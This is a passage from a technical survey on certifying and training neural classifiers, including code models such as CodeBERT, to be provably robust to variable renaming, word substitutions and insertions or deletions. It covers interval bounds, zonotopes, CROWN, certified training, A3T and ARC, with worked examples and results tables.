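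This does not fix the propagation. If the network copies the value $v$ of that node to two places and later subtracts one copy from the other, intervals again give [−1.7, 2.3]. But if only affine steps lie between the copying and the subtraction, one can merge them into a single step, $0.3 + (1 - 1)v$, and get exactly 0.3.

Computing the certificate takes no more computation than before, but the model has to change. CodeBERT reads a sequence of tokens, so a developer who wanted a single node for each variable would have to train a different network. The developer would also need a tool that correctly matches each occurrence to its variable.

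### Trying one variable's names in turn

Another option is to run the interval calculation once for each possible name of one variable, changing all its occurrences together, while the other variables keep their boxes. In each run, $a$ and $b$ are the same known number, so the margin is always 0.3. The prediction is certified if the bound is positive in every run.

With 1,000 names, this takes 1,000 interval calculations, which require about as much computation as 2,000 ordinary predictions. Treating two variables this way would take a million interval calculations. For the two parameters of `av_fft_init`, checking every program directly would take less computation. The approach makes sense when a single variable causes most of the looseness.

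Grouping similar names reduces the number of runs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* splits continuous inputs in a similar way. Splitting the range of $y$ in half narrows the steering network's output from [0, 22] to [2, 20], and the error bound is inversely proportional to the number of pieces. In the renaming example, seven equal pieces are enough. Both occurrences must come from the same piece, so they differ by at most 2/7, and the margin is at least 0.3 − 2/7, or about 0.014. Embeddings with hundreds of numbers would need so many more pieces that most names would be in a group of their own, and grouping would no longer reduce the number of runs.

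There is a cheaper option if the first layer is affine and combines different positions. One can extend the method of Huang and colleagues from single symbols to variables by adding up the weights of all occurrences before choosing a name. Let $P_v$ be the positions where variable $v$ occurs, $w_p$ the weights that a neuron applies at position $p$, $C_v$ the permitted names for $v$, and $c$ the contribution of everything else. The neuron's lowest possible value is

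$$c + \sum_v \min_{n \in C_v} \Big( \sum_{p \in P_v} w_p \Big) \cdot e(n).$$

For seven variables with 1,000 names each, this takes 7,000 small calculations per neuron and covers all 10²¹ renamings. The result is exact except that it allows two variables to share a name. In the example, the weights +1 and −1 sum to zero, so the margin is 0.3 whatever the name. But many networks process each token separately at first and compare occurrences only in later layers, where this formula no longer applies.

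### Keeping linear relations

More precise methods record how each quantity depends on the input. A zonotope represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range from −1 to 1. If both occurrences of the variable use the same symbol $\varepsilon$, the margin becomes $0.3 + \varepsilon - \varepsilon = 0.3$.

Affine steps lose nothing in this form, but ReLU does when its input range $[l, u]$ includes both negative and positive numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* encloses the bent ReLU curve in a parallelogram. It multiplies the input by $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ and adds $\eta = u(1-\lambda)/2$, along with a new symbol that also has weight $\eta$. For an input $\varepsilon$ in [−1, 1], the output is

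$$0.25 + 0.5\varepsilon + 0.25\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the new symbol. This expression ranges from −0.5 to 1, so it includes negative values that ReLU never produces.

Linear bounds work differently. For the same kind of ReLU, they use one line below the curve and one above it:

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron with one of its lines until the bound is a linear function of the input. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended it to networks of almost any structure. When several paths lead back to the same node, the extended algorithm adds their coefficients, so the +1 and −1 in the example cancel. A later version, α-CROWN, also searches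 for the best slope $\alpha$ (*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

How much these methods help depends on where the network copies the name. Suppose the margin in the example is instead $0.3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, which is still 0.3 for every consistent renaming. The table gives the lower bound each method can prove.

| How the name enters the network | True minimum | Intervals | Zonotopes | Linear bounds with the best slope |
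|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent inputs | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| One input, copied before two separate ReLUs | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| One input, copied after a single ReLU | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the last arrangement gives a certificate. When the network applies ReLU to each copy separately, both precise methods approximate the two results independently and lose part of the relation. Using a single node per variable avoids this loss as long as the network does its processing at that node. Single nodes and linear relations therefore work much better together than either does alone. In the first row, zonotopes do worse than intervals because the parallelogram includes negative values.

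A sequence model can get part of the benefit at the last step. Xu and colleagues take the final minimum over the actual candidate words instead of a box, and they can limit how many words change. For renaming, one would add the coefficients for all occurrences of each variable and find the name that lowers the bound most. With a limit of $d$ renamings, one would subtract only the $d$ largest reductions. This would enforce the limit, which plain boxes ignore, and exclude inconsistent names from the final minimum.

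### The price of precision

For a network with $l$ layers of $w$ neurons, Li and colleagues give a running time proportional to $lw^2$ for intervals and $lw^3$ for zonotopes and linear bounds. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the more precise methods could take up to about 1,000 times as long. Zonotopes also gain a new symbol at every ReLU whose input can have either sign, so implementations often discard some symbols, which loosens the bounds.

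Working backwards takes a lot of computation because the method needs a range for every ReLU along the way. Kern and colleagues note that the number of backward passes grows with the square of the number of layers. Xu and colleagues reduce the computation by using intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds only for the output. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still ranks intervals as the fastest and loosest method and α-CROWN as slower but much tighter.

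Methods that approximate each neuron separately also have a limit that extra computing time cannot remove. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) reports that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers lets such methods find its exact output range. Methods that consider several neurons together can find it. In the second row of the table, they would show that the two ReLUs always give the same result. However, according to Li and colleagues, the computation they require can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

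Results on English text suggest that linear bounds can certify much more than intervals for networks trained in the usual way. On film-review sentences with one word replaced, Xu and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy for a transformer of 0.6% with intervals and 65.0% with linear bounds. For an LSTM, linear bounds certified nothing. Li and colleagues add that linear bounds become useless on networks with more than about ten layers, and CodeBERT has twelve transformer layers.

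## Training a model that the bounds can certify

Interval bounds certify almost nothing on a network trained in the usual way, but a developer can train a network so that the bounds can certify it. Jia and colleagues tested this on film reviews in which every word could change to a similar one. Certified accuracy was 0.1% for a convolutional network trained in the usual way and 74.2% for the same kind of network trained on its own interval bounds.

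The evidence on such training comes from English text and images. Nobody seems to have published a code model trained this way, though one may exist.

### Two ways to approximate the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With two classes, it equals $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other class's score.

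A robust model needs a low loss on every member of the perturbation set. With $\theta$ standing for the network's weights, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z \in S(x_i)} L(z, y_i; \theta).$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss. Computing it exactly would require checking every variant of every training example, so researchers approximate it from below or from above.

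Adversarial training uses an attack to search some members of $S(x)$, then trains the model on the one with the highest loss. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack may have missed a worse member. Certified training uses abstraction instead of search. Interval propagation gives a lower bound on the margin, and therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which the model is trained to minimize.

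The toy network in the previous section had margins of 0.6 for `nbits`, 0.4 for `size` and 0.6 for `mp3`, while the best interval bound from the original box was 0.2. If its prediction is correct, a search that tried only `mp3` would give a loss of 0.44. The true worst-case loss is 0.51, and the interval bound gives 0.60.

Once the upper bound falls below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), every margin must be positive, so the input is certified. But part of the upper bound comes from the looseness of the intervals, so training changes the weights to tighten the bounds even where the model was already robust. This can reduce ordinary accuracy.

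When there are more than two classes, Huang and colleagues set the correct class's score to its lower bound and every other score to its upper bound, then compute the loss as usual. These steps use ordinary arithmetic, so standard training algorithms can compute how each weight affects the bound. Jia and colleagues found that each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in normal training.

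### Starting gently

Certified training usually begins with something close to normal training. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixed loss,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{L}(x,y),$$

where $\overline{L}$ is the upper bound on the worst-case loss. They raise $\kappa$ gradually from 0 to a final value, which was 0.8 for film reviews. Huang and colleagues raise the weight on the upper bound from 0 to 0.75.

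Jia and colleagues also start with tiny boxes and widen them. If $e$ is a number in the original word's embedding and $[\ell, u]$ is the full range, the range at stage $\epsilon$ is

$$[\,e - \epsilon(e - \ell),\; e + \epsilon(u - e)\,],$$

with $\epsilon$ rising from 0 to 1. In the toy example, the first number for `nbits` is 0.2 and its full range is [−0.2, 0.4]. Halfway through the schedule the range would be [0, 0.3].

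Without these precautions, training can produce a useless model. The bounds of an untrained network can be so wide that the easiest way to narrow them is to give every input the same output. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, saw what looks like this collapse when they deliberately loosened the intervals while training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At the loosest setting, four of their six variants had a certified accuracy of 11.3% in every run, which is about what a network would score by answering "1" to every image.

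Jia and colleagues tested the two schedules separately on 1,000 film reviews. The bag-of-words model averages the word embeddings and ignores word order. The figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Schedule | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $\kappa$ and widen the boxes | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Raise $\kappa$, full boxes from the start | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
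| Full $\kappa$ from the start, widen the boxes | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Full $\kappa$ and full boxes from the start | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

Widening the boxes gradually helped in every comparison, sometimes by about 20 points. Raising $\kappa$ gradually did not help when the boxes were also growing. Differences of one or two points mean little with 1,000 reviews.

Image experiments support the opposite conclusion about $\kappa$. Later work had dropped the gradual shift from the normal loss to the upper bound, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that restoring it was crucial for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. A developer working on code would have to try training with and without the gradual shift.

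In one of their smaller experiments, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a short sequence matched, while any word in between could change. Code poses a similar problem when a model has to compare two distant uses of a variable. Training got stuck unless it began with a long period of normal training, here 50 passes through the data. With that start, the LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 100%.

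### Results on substituted words and characters

Jia and colleagues used two standard datasets. IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each word had up to eight substitutes with similar meanings, and a language model filtered out implausible ones at test time. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on four random variants of each example.

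The attack in the table is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines promising variants. Each cell gives attack accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| Data and model | Normal training | Random variants | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
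| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention model | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Exhaustive accuracy must lie between the two figures in each cell. It is therefore between 74.2% and 75.0% for the certified convolutional network on IMDB, but could be from 0.3% to 35.2% for the network trained on random variants. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

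Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. The network got only 86% of its training reviews right, and making it deeper or wider did not help. This suggests that the training objective, rather than a lack of capacity, limited its accuracy.

The trained layer that transforms each embedding before the box is drawn was essential. Jia and colleagues could not get the convolutional network's certified accuracy above 52.2% when they removed this layer or drew the box before it. Certified training with the layer in place made the boxes smaller for 78.2% of the words that had substitutes.

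Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on film-review sentences and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They allowed up to three changes per film-review sentence and two per news article. Their perturbation sets were small enough to enumerate, so they could measure exhaustive accuracy directly. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy.

| Training | Reviews, typing errors | Reviews, synonyms | News, typing errors |
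|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 / 10.3 | 84.8 / 69.8 | 89.5 / 65.1 |
| Random variants | 79.8 / 13.7 | 85.4 / 71.6 | 88.4 / 72.0 |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0 / 25.8 | 85.0 / 74.6 | 90.5 / 81.6 |
| Certified | 74.2 / 73.1 | 81.7 / 76.5 | 87.6 / 87.1 |

Certified training gave the most robust model in all three cases. It beat adversarial training by 47.3 points for typing errors in reviews but by only 1.9 points for synonyms. A review sentence had up to 1,436,026 variants with typing errors and up to 5,136 with synonyms, and an attack is more likely to miss a variant that the model misclassifies in the larger set.

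Huang and colleagues' curves show certified accuracy close to exhaustive accuracy for the certified models. For the other models, it was much lower unless the embeddings placed synonyms close together. Such embeddings increased the number of sentences that interval bounds could certify by up to 33.2%.

### A3T: search for some changes, bounds for others

The intervals in these experiments work only when every variant has the same length. Deleting a word or inserting a character shifts everything after it, so one cannot put an interval around each position. Zhang and colleagues designed A3T in 2020 to train on both kinds of change. It divides the specification into two groups, searches through one and bounds the other.

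Suppose the specification allows two stop words to be deleted and two words to be replaced with synonyms. A3T first searches for the two sets of deletions that do the most damage. For each of the two shortened sentences, it then uses intervals to bound the loss over every permitted choice of synonyms. The higher of the two bounds becomes the training loss:

$$\max_{z \,\in\, \text{search}(S_{\text{search}},\, x)} \overline{L}\big(S_{\text{abs}}(z),\, y\big).$$

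This number can be below the true worst-case loss, because the search may miss the worst deletions, or above it, because the intervals may overestimate the effect of the synonyms. Zhang and colleagues mixed this number with the normal loss and gradually increased its weight. They chose by hand which changes went into which group.

#### A hull enlarged by δ

For the bounded group, A3T uses the tighter shape that Huang and colleagues introduced in place of a box. This shape reflects the limit on the number of changes. Zhang and colleagues extended it from single substitutions to any change that preserves length.

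Suppose a typing error can turn "a" into "z" and "b" into "g", and the string "ab" can have up to $\delta = 2$ errors. For simplicity, we place "ab" at the point (0, 0), "zb" at (1, 0) and "ag" at (0, 1), so "zg", the string with both errors, is at (1, 1). This point is outside the triangle formed by the other three. If we double the triangle's size while keeping "ab" fixed, the other two corners move to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and "zg" lies on the long edge.

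In general, one lists every string $x_i$ that a single change can produce and moves it $\delta$ times as far from the original:

$$v_i = x + \delta\,(x_i - x).$$

The convex hull of $x$ and these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them, includes every string with up to $\delta$ changes. This is because changes at separate positions add up, so a string with $k$ changes equals $x$ plus $k$ of the differences $x_i - x$. Each difference is $1/\delta$ of the way from $x$ to a corner, so the weights on the corners add up to $k/\delta$, which is at most 1. When there are several kinds of change, $\delta$ is the sum of their limits.

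A3T passes the hull's corners through the network's first layer, records the range of each output and propagates those ranges as intervals through the remaining layers. The hull can be tighter or looser than a box. Suppose ten positions can each raise a neuron's value by 1, and at most two may change. The box allows an increase of 10, while the hull gives the exact maximum, 2. If one position can instead add 1 and the other nine only 0.1 each, still with at most two changes, the true maximum is 1.1, but the box gives 1.9 and the hull gives 2.

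The same construction should work for renaming, although Zhang and colleagues did not try it. Each corner would represent changing all occurrences of one variable to one new name. Seven variables and 1,000 names of equal token length would give 7,000 corners. Every point in the hull would give all occurrences of a variable the same embedding, so the input would contain no inconsistent renamings. They could still return after the first layer if that layer processes the occurrences separately.

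#### Results on AG News and SST2

Zhang and colleagues tested nine specifications on AG News and SST2, another set of film-review sentences. Each specification combined substitutions, which A3T bounded, with other changes, which it searched. The specifications allowed up to two changes of each kind, or one for character changes in SST2. On AG News, the researchers confined the changes to the first 30 or 35 characters so that they could enumerate them. The table gives exhaustive accuracy in percent.

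| Data and additional change | Normal | HotFlip training | A3T with HotFlip | A3T with full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, swap characters | 60.1 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| AG News, delete characters | 62.5 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| AG News, insert characters | 59.0 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| SST2, delete stop words | 64.4 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| SST2, duplicate words | 47.9 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
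| SST2, delete stop words and duplicate words | 42.4 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| SST2, swap characters | 23.0 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| SST2, delete a character | 25.8 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
| SST2, insert a character | 24.4 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

A3T with full search did best every time, averaging 21.4 points above normal training and 7.8 above HotFlip training. Zhang and colleagues give these averages as 20.3 and 6.7, apparently because their table lists one gain of 25.7 points as 15.7. The extra robustness barely reduced ordinary accuracy on AG News, but reduced it by 2.5 to 6.8 points on SST2.

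Swapping and substituting characters both preserve length, so Zhang and colleagues could also train on bounds alone for that combination. On AG News this worked as well as A3T, with an exhaustive accuracy of 86.9%. On SST2, training on bounds alone gave much lower ordinary accuracy than A3T with full search (58.8% against 70.2%) but nearly the same exhaustive accuracy (47.0% against 48.7%). A3T with HotFlip had an exhaustive accuracy of only 35.2%.

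None of these SST2 models performs well. Zhang and colleagues report equal numbers of positive and negative test sentences, so a model that labeled every sentence positive would have an exhaustive accuracy of 50%, which is higher than both 47.0% and 48.7%.

A3T does not produce certificates. Part of its training loss comes from a search, and Zhang and colleagues evaluate the trained models by attack and enumeration. Their later system, ARC, computes bounds that also cover changes in length.

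A similar division might suit code, with bounds for renaming and a search for the best place to insert dead code. Certifying the trained model against both renaming and dead-code insertion would still require a separate method.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse models

Loose bounds reduce accuracy, but training with the tighter methods from the previous section often gives worse results. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound and certified each version with the bound used to train it. They measured tightness on a normally trained network, and higher numbers mean tighter bounds.

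| Bounds used | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| Intervals at uncertain ReLUs, exact affine steps | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| Intervals for inner layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that this could not happen between a method and a strictly tighter one if training always found the best possible weights. Training must therefore be failing to find them, and they identify two causes.

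The first is sudden jumps in the bound. CROWN's line below each uncertain ReLU switches between a slope of 0 and a slope of 1, depending on the input range. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ for $x$ in [−1, 1], where $w$ is a weight. For $w$ between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower bound is 1. Just above 0, the slope switches and the bound drops to almost 0, then rises with $w$. Training to raise the bound from $w = 0.1$ would follow the gradient towards a larger $w$, although moving back to $w = 0$ would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1. Intervals give the correct minimum of 1 on both sides of $w = 0$.

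The second cause is that some bounds depend on the weights in a very complicated way. As the first layer's weights change along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear, while zonotope and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree grows rapidly with the size of the network. The degree can be as high as 60,000 for three affine layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs between them. Such functions can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

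Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods, but fixing one problem often made another worse, and no repaired version beat intervals. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead changed the training procedure by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow dips. In their main comparison, this raised certified accuracy with CROWN-style bounds from 90.04% to 91.88%, above the 91.23% that intervals achieved with ordinary training. Tight bounds can therefore help, but the gain was small and the procedure takes more computation.

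### Small boxes and expressive losses

Most recent methods keep intervals but apply them less strictly during training. SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), runs an attack, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point it finds. The smaller box gives tighter bounds and interferes less with ordinary learning. It doesn't cover the whole perturbation set, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still sound because a separate method checks the full set after training.

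*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) generalises the idea. It calls a loss expressive if one setting, $\alpha$, can move it smoothly from the attack's lower bound to the interval upper bound. The simplest example, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\overline{L}.$$

In the toy example, an attack that found `size` would give a loss of 0.51 and the intervals give 0.60, so $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 0.56. A related loss, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead of the losses.

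De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, improved these losses by also training the network to imitate the internal values of an adversarially trained one. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range. Imitation raised the certified accuracy of CC-IBP from 63.51% to 64.43% and its ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%.

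The adversarially trained network classified 73.26% of the images correctly under attack, but De Palma could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images checked. A second network, given certified training to imitate the first, was slightly less accurate under attack (70.71%) but had a certified accuracy of 64.4%.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes intervals as the core of all recent leading methods. Kaulen and colleagues found less progress than the published figures suggest when they tuned older and newer methods equally thoroughly and compared them over a range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. With small pixel changes, SABR and MTL-IBP performed best. With changes of up to 8/255, the differences between methods were modest, and plain interval training was still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered most.

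They also point out that researchers commonly choose training settings on the test set, which inflates the results. With settings chosen on separate data, every method did worse on CIFAR-10.

### What would change for code

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their code models on variants found by an attack, so their training loss was a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Replacing it with an upper bound for renaming raises some problems that don't arise with synonym substitutions or pixel changes.

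Renaming is likely to give wide boxes, so it probably resembles large pixel changes more than small ones. Newer methods have gained little on large pixel changes. Training can shrink the boxes by moving the embeddings of permitted names closer together. But if every variable can take any name on the same list, shrinking the boxes this way pushes the model towards ignoring those names altogether.

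Jia and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for text, giving the same embedding to all words connected by a chain of permitted substitutions. It would have merged 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good" and "bad". For code, the loss of information might be acceptable, since a program runs the same whatever its variables are called. In that case it would be simpler to replace every name with a standard placeholder before classification, which guarantees robustness to renaming without certified training. Certified training is more useful if the model should still learn from names, for instance when only one or two may change.

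The network itself is the other problem, because interval bounds get looser with depth. The text models in these experiments had only a few layers. To certify a pretrained transformer such as CodeBERT, developers would need bounds that work through its attention layers and a way to train on those bounds without losing what the model learned in pretraining.

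## Certifying insertions, deletions and other changes of length

The interval bounds described so far work only if every variant of an input has the same length, but many program rewrites add or remove tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021 with ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification). ARC certifies LSTMs, which their earlier method, A3T, could not bound because its hull needs an affine first layer. All of ARC's results come from English film reviews, so we can only infer from its rules how well it would handle source code.

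### Why shifted tokens defeat a box

A box gives each position in the input its own range. If one of the first two words in "to the movie" may be deleted, the first position can hold "to" or "the", the second "the" or "movie", and the third "movie" or nothing. Ranges that cover these options allow eight combinations, but only three belong to the perturbation set. The other five include "the the movie" and "to the".

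The mixing is worse in code. Putting `if (0) { int v = 0; }` at the start of a function moves every later token 11 places to the right. Each range would have to cover two unrelated tokens, perhaps a bracket and a variable name, and the box would contain every mixture of the original and the shifted program.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, tried drawing the box later in the network. Their convolutional networks add up the results from all positions into a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the text. A box can enclose the lists for all variants of a text, but only after every variant has been run through the network up to that point. For one inserted, deleted or replaced character in AG News, this method took 31.5 seconds per text and certified 29.1% of the texts. Running the whole network on every variant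 took 29.1 seconds per text and gave the exact answer, 62.1%.

Their method, LipsLev, instead bounds how much a single edit can change the score. It certified 38.8% of the texts against one edit, taking about a hundredth of a second per text, but only 13.9% against two.

### A recursion over states

An LSTM avoids the problem of shifted positions because it has no fixed positions. It starts from a state $h_0$, a list of numbers, and updates the state with each token. The classifier computes its scores from the final state. Once the network has processed the beginning of a program, that beginning can affect the prediction only through the current state.

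If several variants begin with the same tokens, ARC processes those tokens once. If several variants begin differently but have the same remaining tokens, it encloses their states in one interval and continues from that interval.

To know which variants it can combine, ARC labels each set of states with three things: the number $i$ of output tokens so far, the number $j$ of input tokens they came from, and a list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ of how often each transformation has occurred. Suppose transformation $T_k$ replaces $s_k$ tokens with $t_k$ tokens. The set of states is then

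$$H^{c}_{i,j} = \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^{c}_{i-1,\,j-1}\} \;\cup\; \bigcup_{k} \{\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k(x_{j-s_k+1}, \dots, x_j),\; h \in H^{c-e_k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}.$$

The first part covers variants that keep the last input token. The second covers variants that replace the last $s_k$ tokens, for every transformation whose match function accepts those tokens. The list $c - e_k$ is $c$ with one fewer use of $T_k$. If $z$ has several tokens, the LSTM processes them in turn, and if $z$ is empty, the state stays the same.

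Zhang and colleagues prove that this recursion produces exactly the final states of all the variants. Running it exactly would still be too slow, because the number of states can grow as fast as the number of variants. ARC therefore replaces each set of states with the smallest interval that contains it. For example, it joins [1, 2] and [10, 12] into [1, 12]. The bound is sound because the interval contains every state in the set, but it may be loose because the interval also includes values, such as 5, that no variant produces. As before, ARC encloses substitute words in a box, and it uses the rules of Jia and colleagues to pass the intervals through the LSTM's multiplications.

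### "To the movie", step by step

Suppose one rule deletes "to" or "the", another replaces "movie" with "film" or "movies", and each may apply once. This gives three choices for the deletion (including none) and three for the last word, for a total of nine variants.

In a toy version, the state is a single number that starts at 0. Each word halves the state and then adds its own number: 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 0.8 for "film" and 1.2 for "movies". A real LSTM has a more complicated update, but the method for tracking the state is the same.

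| Input covered | Deletions | Substitutions | Variants | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0 | 0 | "to" | 0.2 |
| to | 1 | 0 | (empty) | 0 |
| to the | 0 | 0 | "to the" | 0.5 |
| to the | 1 | 0 | "the", "to" | [0.2, 0.4] |
| to the movie | 0 | 0 | "to the movie" | 1.25 |
| to the movie | 0 | 1 | "to the film", "to the movies" | [1.05, 1.45] |
| to the movie | 1 | 0 | "the movie", "to movie" | [1.1, 1.2] |
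| to the movie | 1 | 1 | "the film", "the movies", "to film", "to movies" | [0.9, 1.4] |

The first join happens in the fourth row. Deleting "to" leaves "the", with state 0.4, and deleting "the" leaves "to", with state 0.2. Both variants have used one deletion and have only "movie" left to process, so ARC continues with the interval [0.2, 0.4].

Joining the last four rows gives [0.9, 1.45]. If the margin is the final state minus 0.5, it is at least 0.4, which certifies all nine variants. The bound happens to be exact here, but if the state held more numbers, a join would mix numbers from different variants, as the boxes around names do.

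ARC takes seven interval steps for this phrase. Processing the nine variants separately would take 21 ordinary steps, or 12 if the steps for shared beginnings were computed only once. An interval step takes about as much computation as two ordinary steps, so ARC saves nothing over the 12-step method on such a small set.

### The same steps on a loop

The loop from the second section, `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) if (k > 0) k -= a[i];`, has 26 tokens. One rule could turn `i++` into `i += 1`, and another could turn `k > 0` into `0 < k`.

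ARC processes the first nine tokens once. The increment rule matches the next four, `; i ++ )`, so ARC computes one state for those four tokens and another for the five tokens `; i += 1 )` instead. Both states have covered 13 input tokens, but one variant now has 13 output tokens and the other has 14. This one-token shift doesn't matter because the LSTM processes the next token from each state. The comparison rule then splits each state again.

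This takes 70 steps, while processing the four programs separately takes 106. Each rule matches only once, so each of the four final states belongs to a single program, and the only looseness comes from joining the states at the end. Computing the margin for each state separately would avoid this looseness.

The saving is much larger if the rule can apply in many places. A function with twenty such loops has 2²⁰ (about a million) versions if any of the increments can change, but ARC needs only 21 intervals at each position, one for each possible number of changed loops. The drawback is that the interval for ten changed loops has to contain the states of 184,756 versions.

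### The cost of keeping count

Most of the sets $H^{c}_{i,j}$ are empty, because the input position and the list of changes determine the length of the output:

$$i = j + \sum_k c_k\,(t_k - s_k).$$

ARC therefore needs one interval for each input position and each possible list $c$. With a limit of $\delta_k$ on transformation $T_k$, there are $\prod_k (\delta_k + 1)$ such lists. Zhang and colleagues give the number of LSTM steps, for replacements of bounded length, as

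$$O\Big(\text{length} \cdot n \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\Big).$$

If up to four stop words can be deleted and up to two words replaced with synonyms, the 56-word text has up to 68,002 variants. ARC needs 56 × 5 × 3 = 840 intervals. It can reach each one by keeping, replacing or deleting a word. Deletion requires no LSTM step, so ARC takes at most two interval steps for each, or 1,680 in total. Processing every variant separately could take more than 3.5 million ordinary steps.

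The product becomes a problem when there are many kinds of change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had eight code transformations. Allowing each one up to twice would give 3⁸ = 6,561 intervals per position, while allowing two changes in total would give only 45. A developer with many kinds of rewrite would therefore do better to limit the total.

For LSTMs that average all their states instead of using only the last one, ARC also needs the states in the middle of a replacement. If "to the" becomes "the to", for instance, the basic recursion never records the state after "the". Zhang and colleagues give a second recursion that includes these states, but it multiplies the amount of computation by the length of the longest replacement. For networks that also process the input backwards, they reverse both the text and the rules.

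### How much ARC certified

Zhang and colleagues used ARC's bounds for both certified training and certification. The table shows their results for LSTMs on SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Each cell gives certified accuracy followed by exhaustive accuracy, in percent, with up to two changes of each kind.

| Allowed changes | Normal training | HotFlip training | ARC training |
|---|---|---|---|
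| Delete stop words, use synonyms | 4.6 / 68.9 | 4.3 / 74.6 | 72.5 / 77.0 |
| Duplicate words, use synonyms | 0.6 / 55.1 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 58.7 / 64.0 |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | 1.2 / 65.2 | 0.0 / 68.7 | 69.4 / 74.6 |

On the ARC-trained models, the bounds certified between 92% and 94% of the sentences that passed the exhaustive check. On the other models, the bounds certified almost no sentences. ARC training lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

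Testing with the HotFlip attack gave the wrong ranking in all three cases. The models trained against HotFlip scored higher than the ARC-trained ones under that attack, for example 75.9% to 70.0% for duplicated words and synonyms, but lower under the exhaustive check.

The 58.7% in the second row corrects the 55.4% reported in the 2021 paper. *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software*, a doctoral thesis (Zhang, 2024), explains that the first implementation included some variants with three duplicated words when the limit was two. The old certificates were still valid because they covered more variants than necessary, but the extra variants made the bounds too loose to certify some sentences. The model's exhaustive accuracy did not change.

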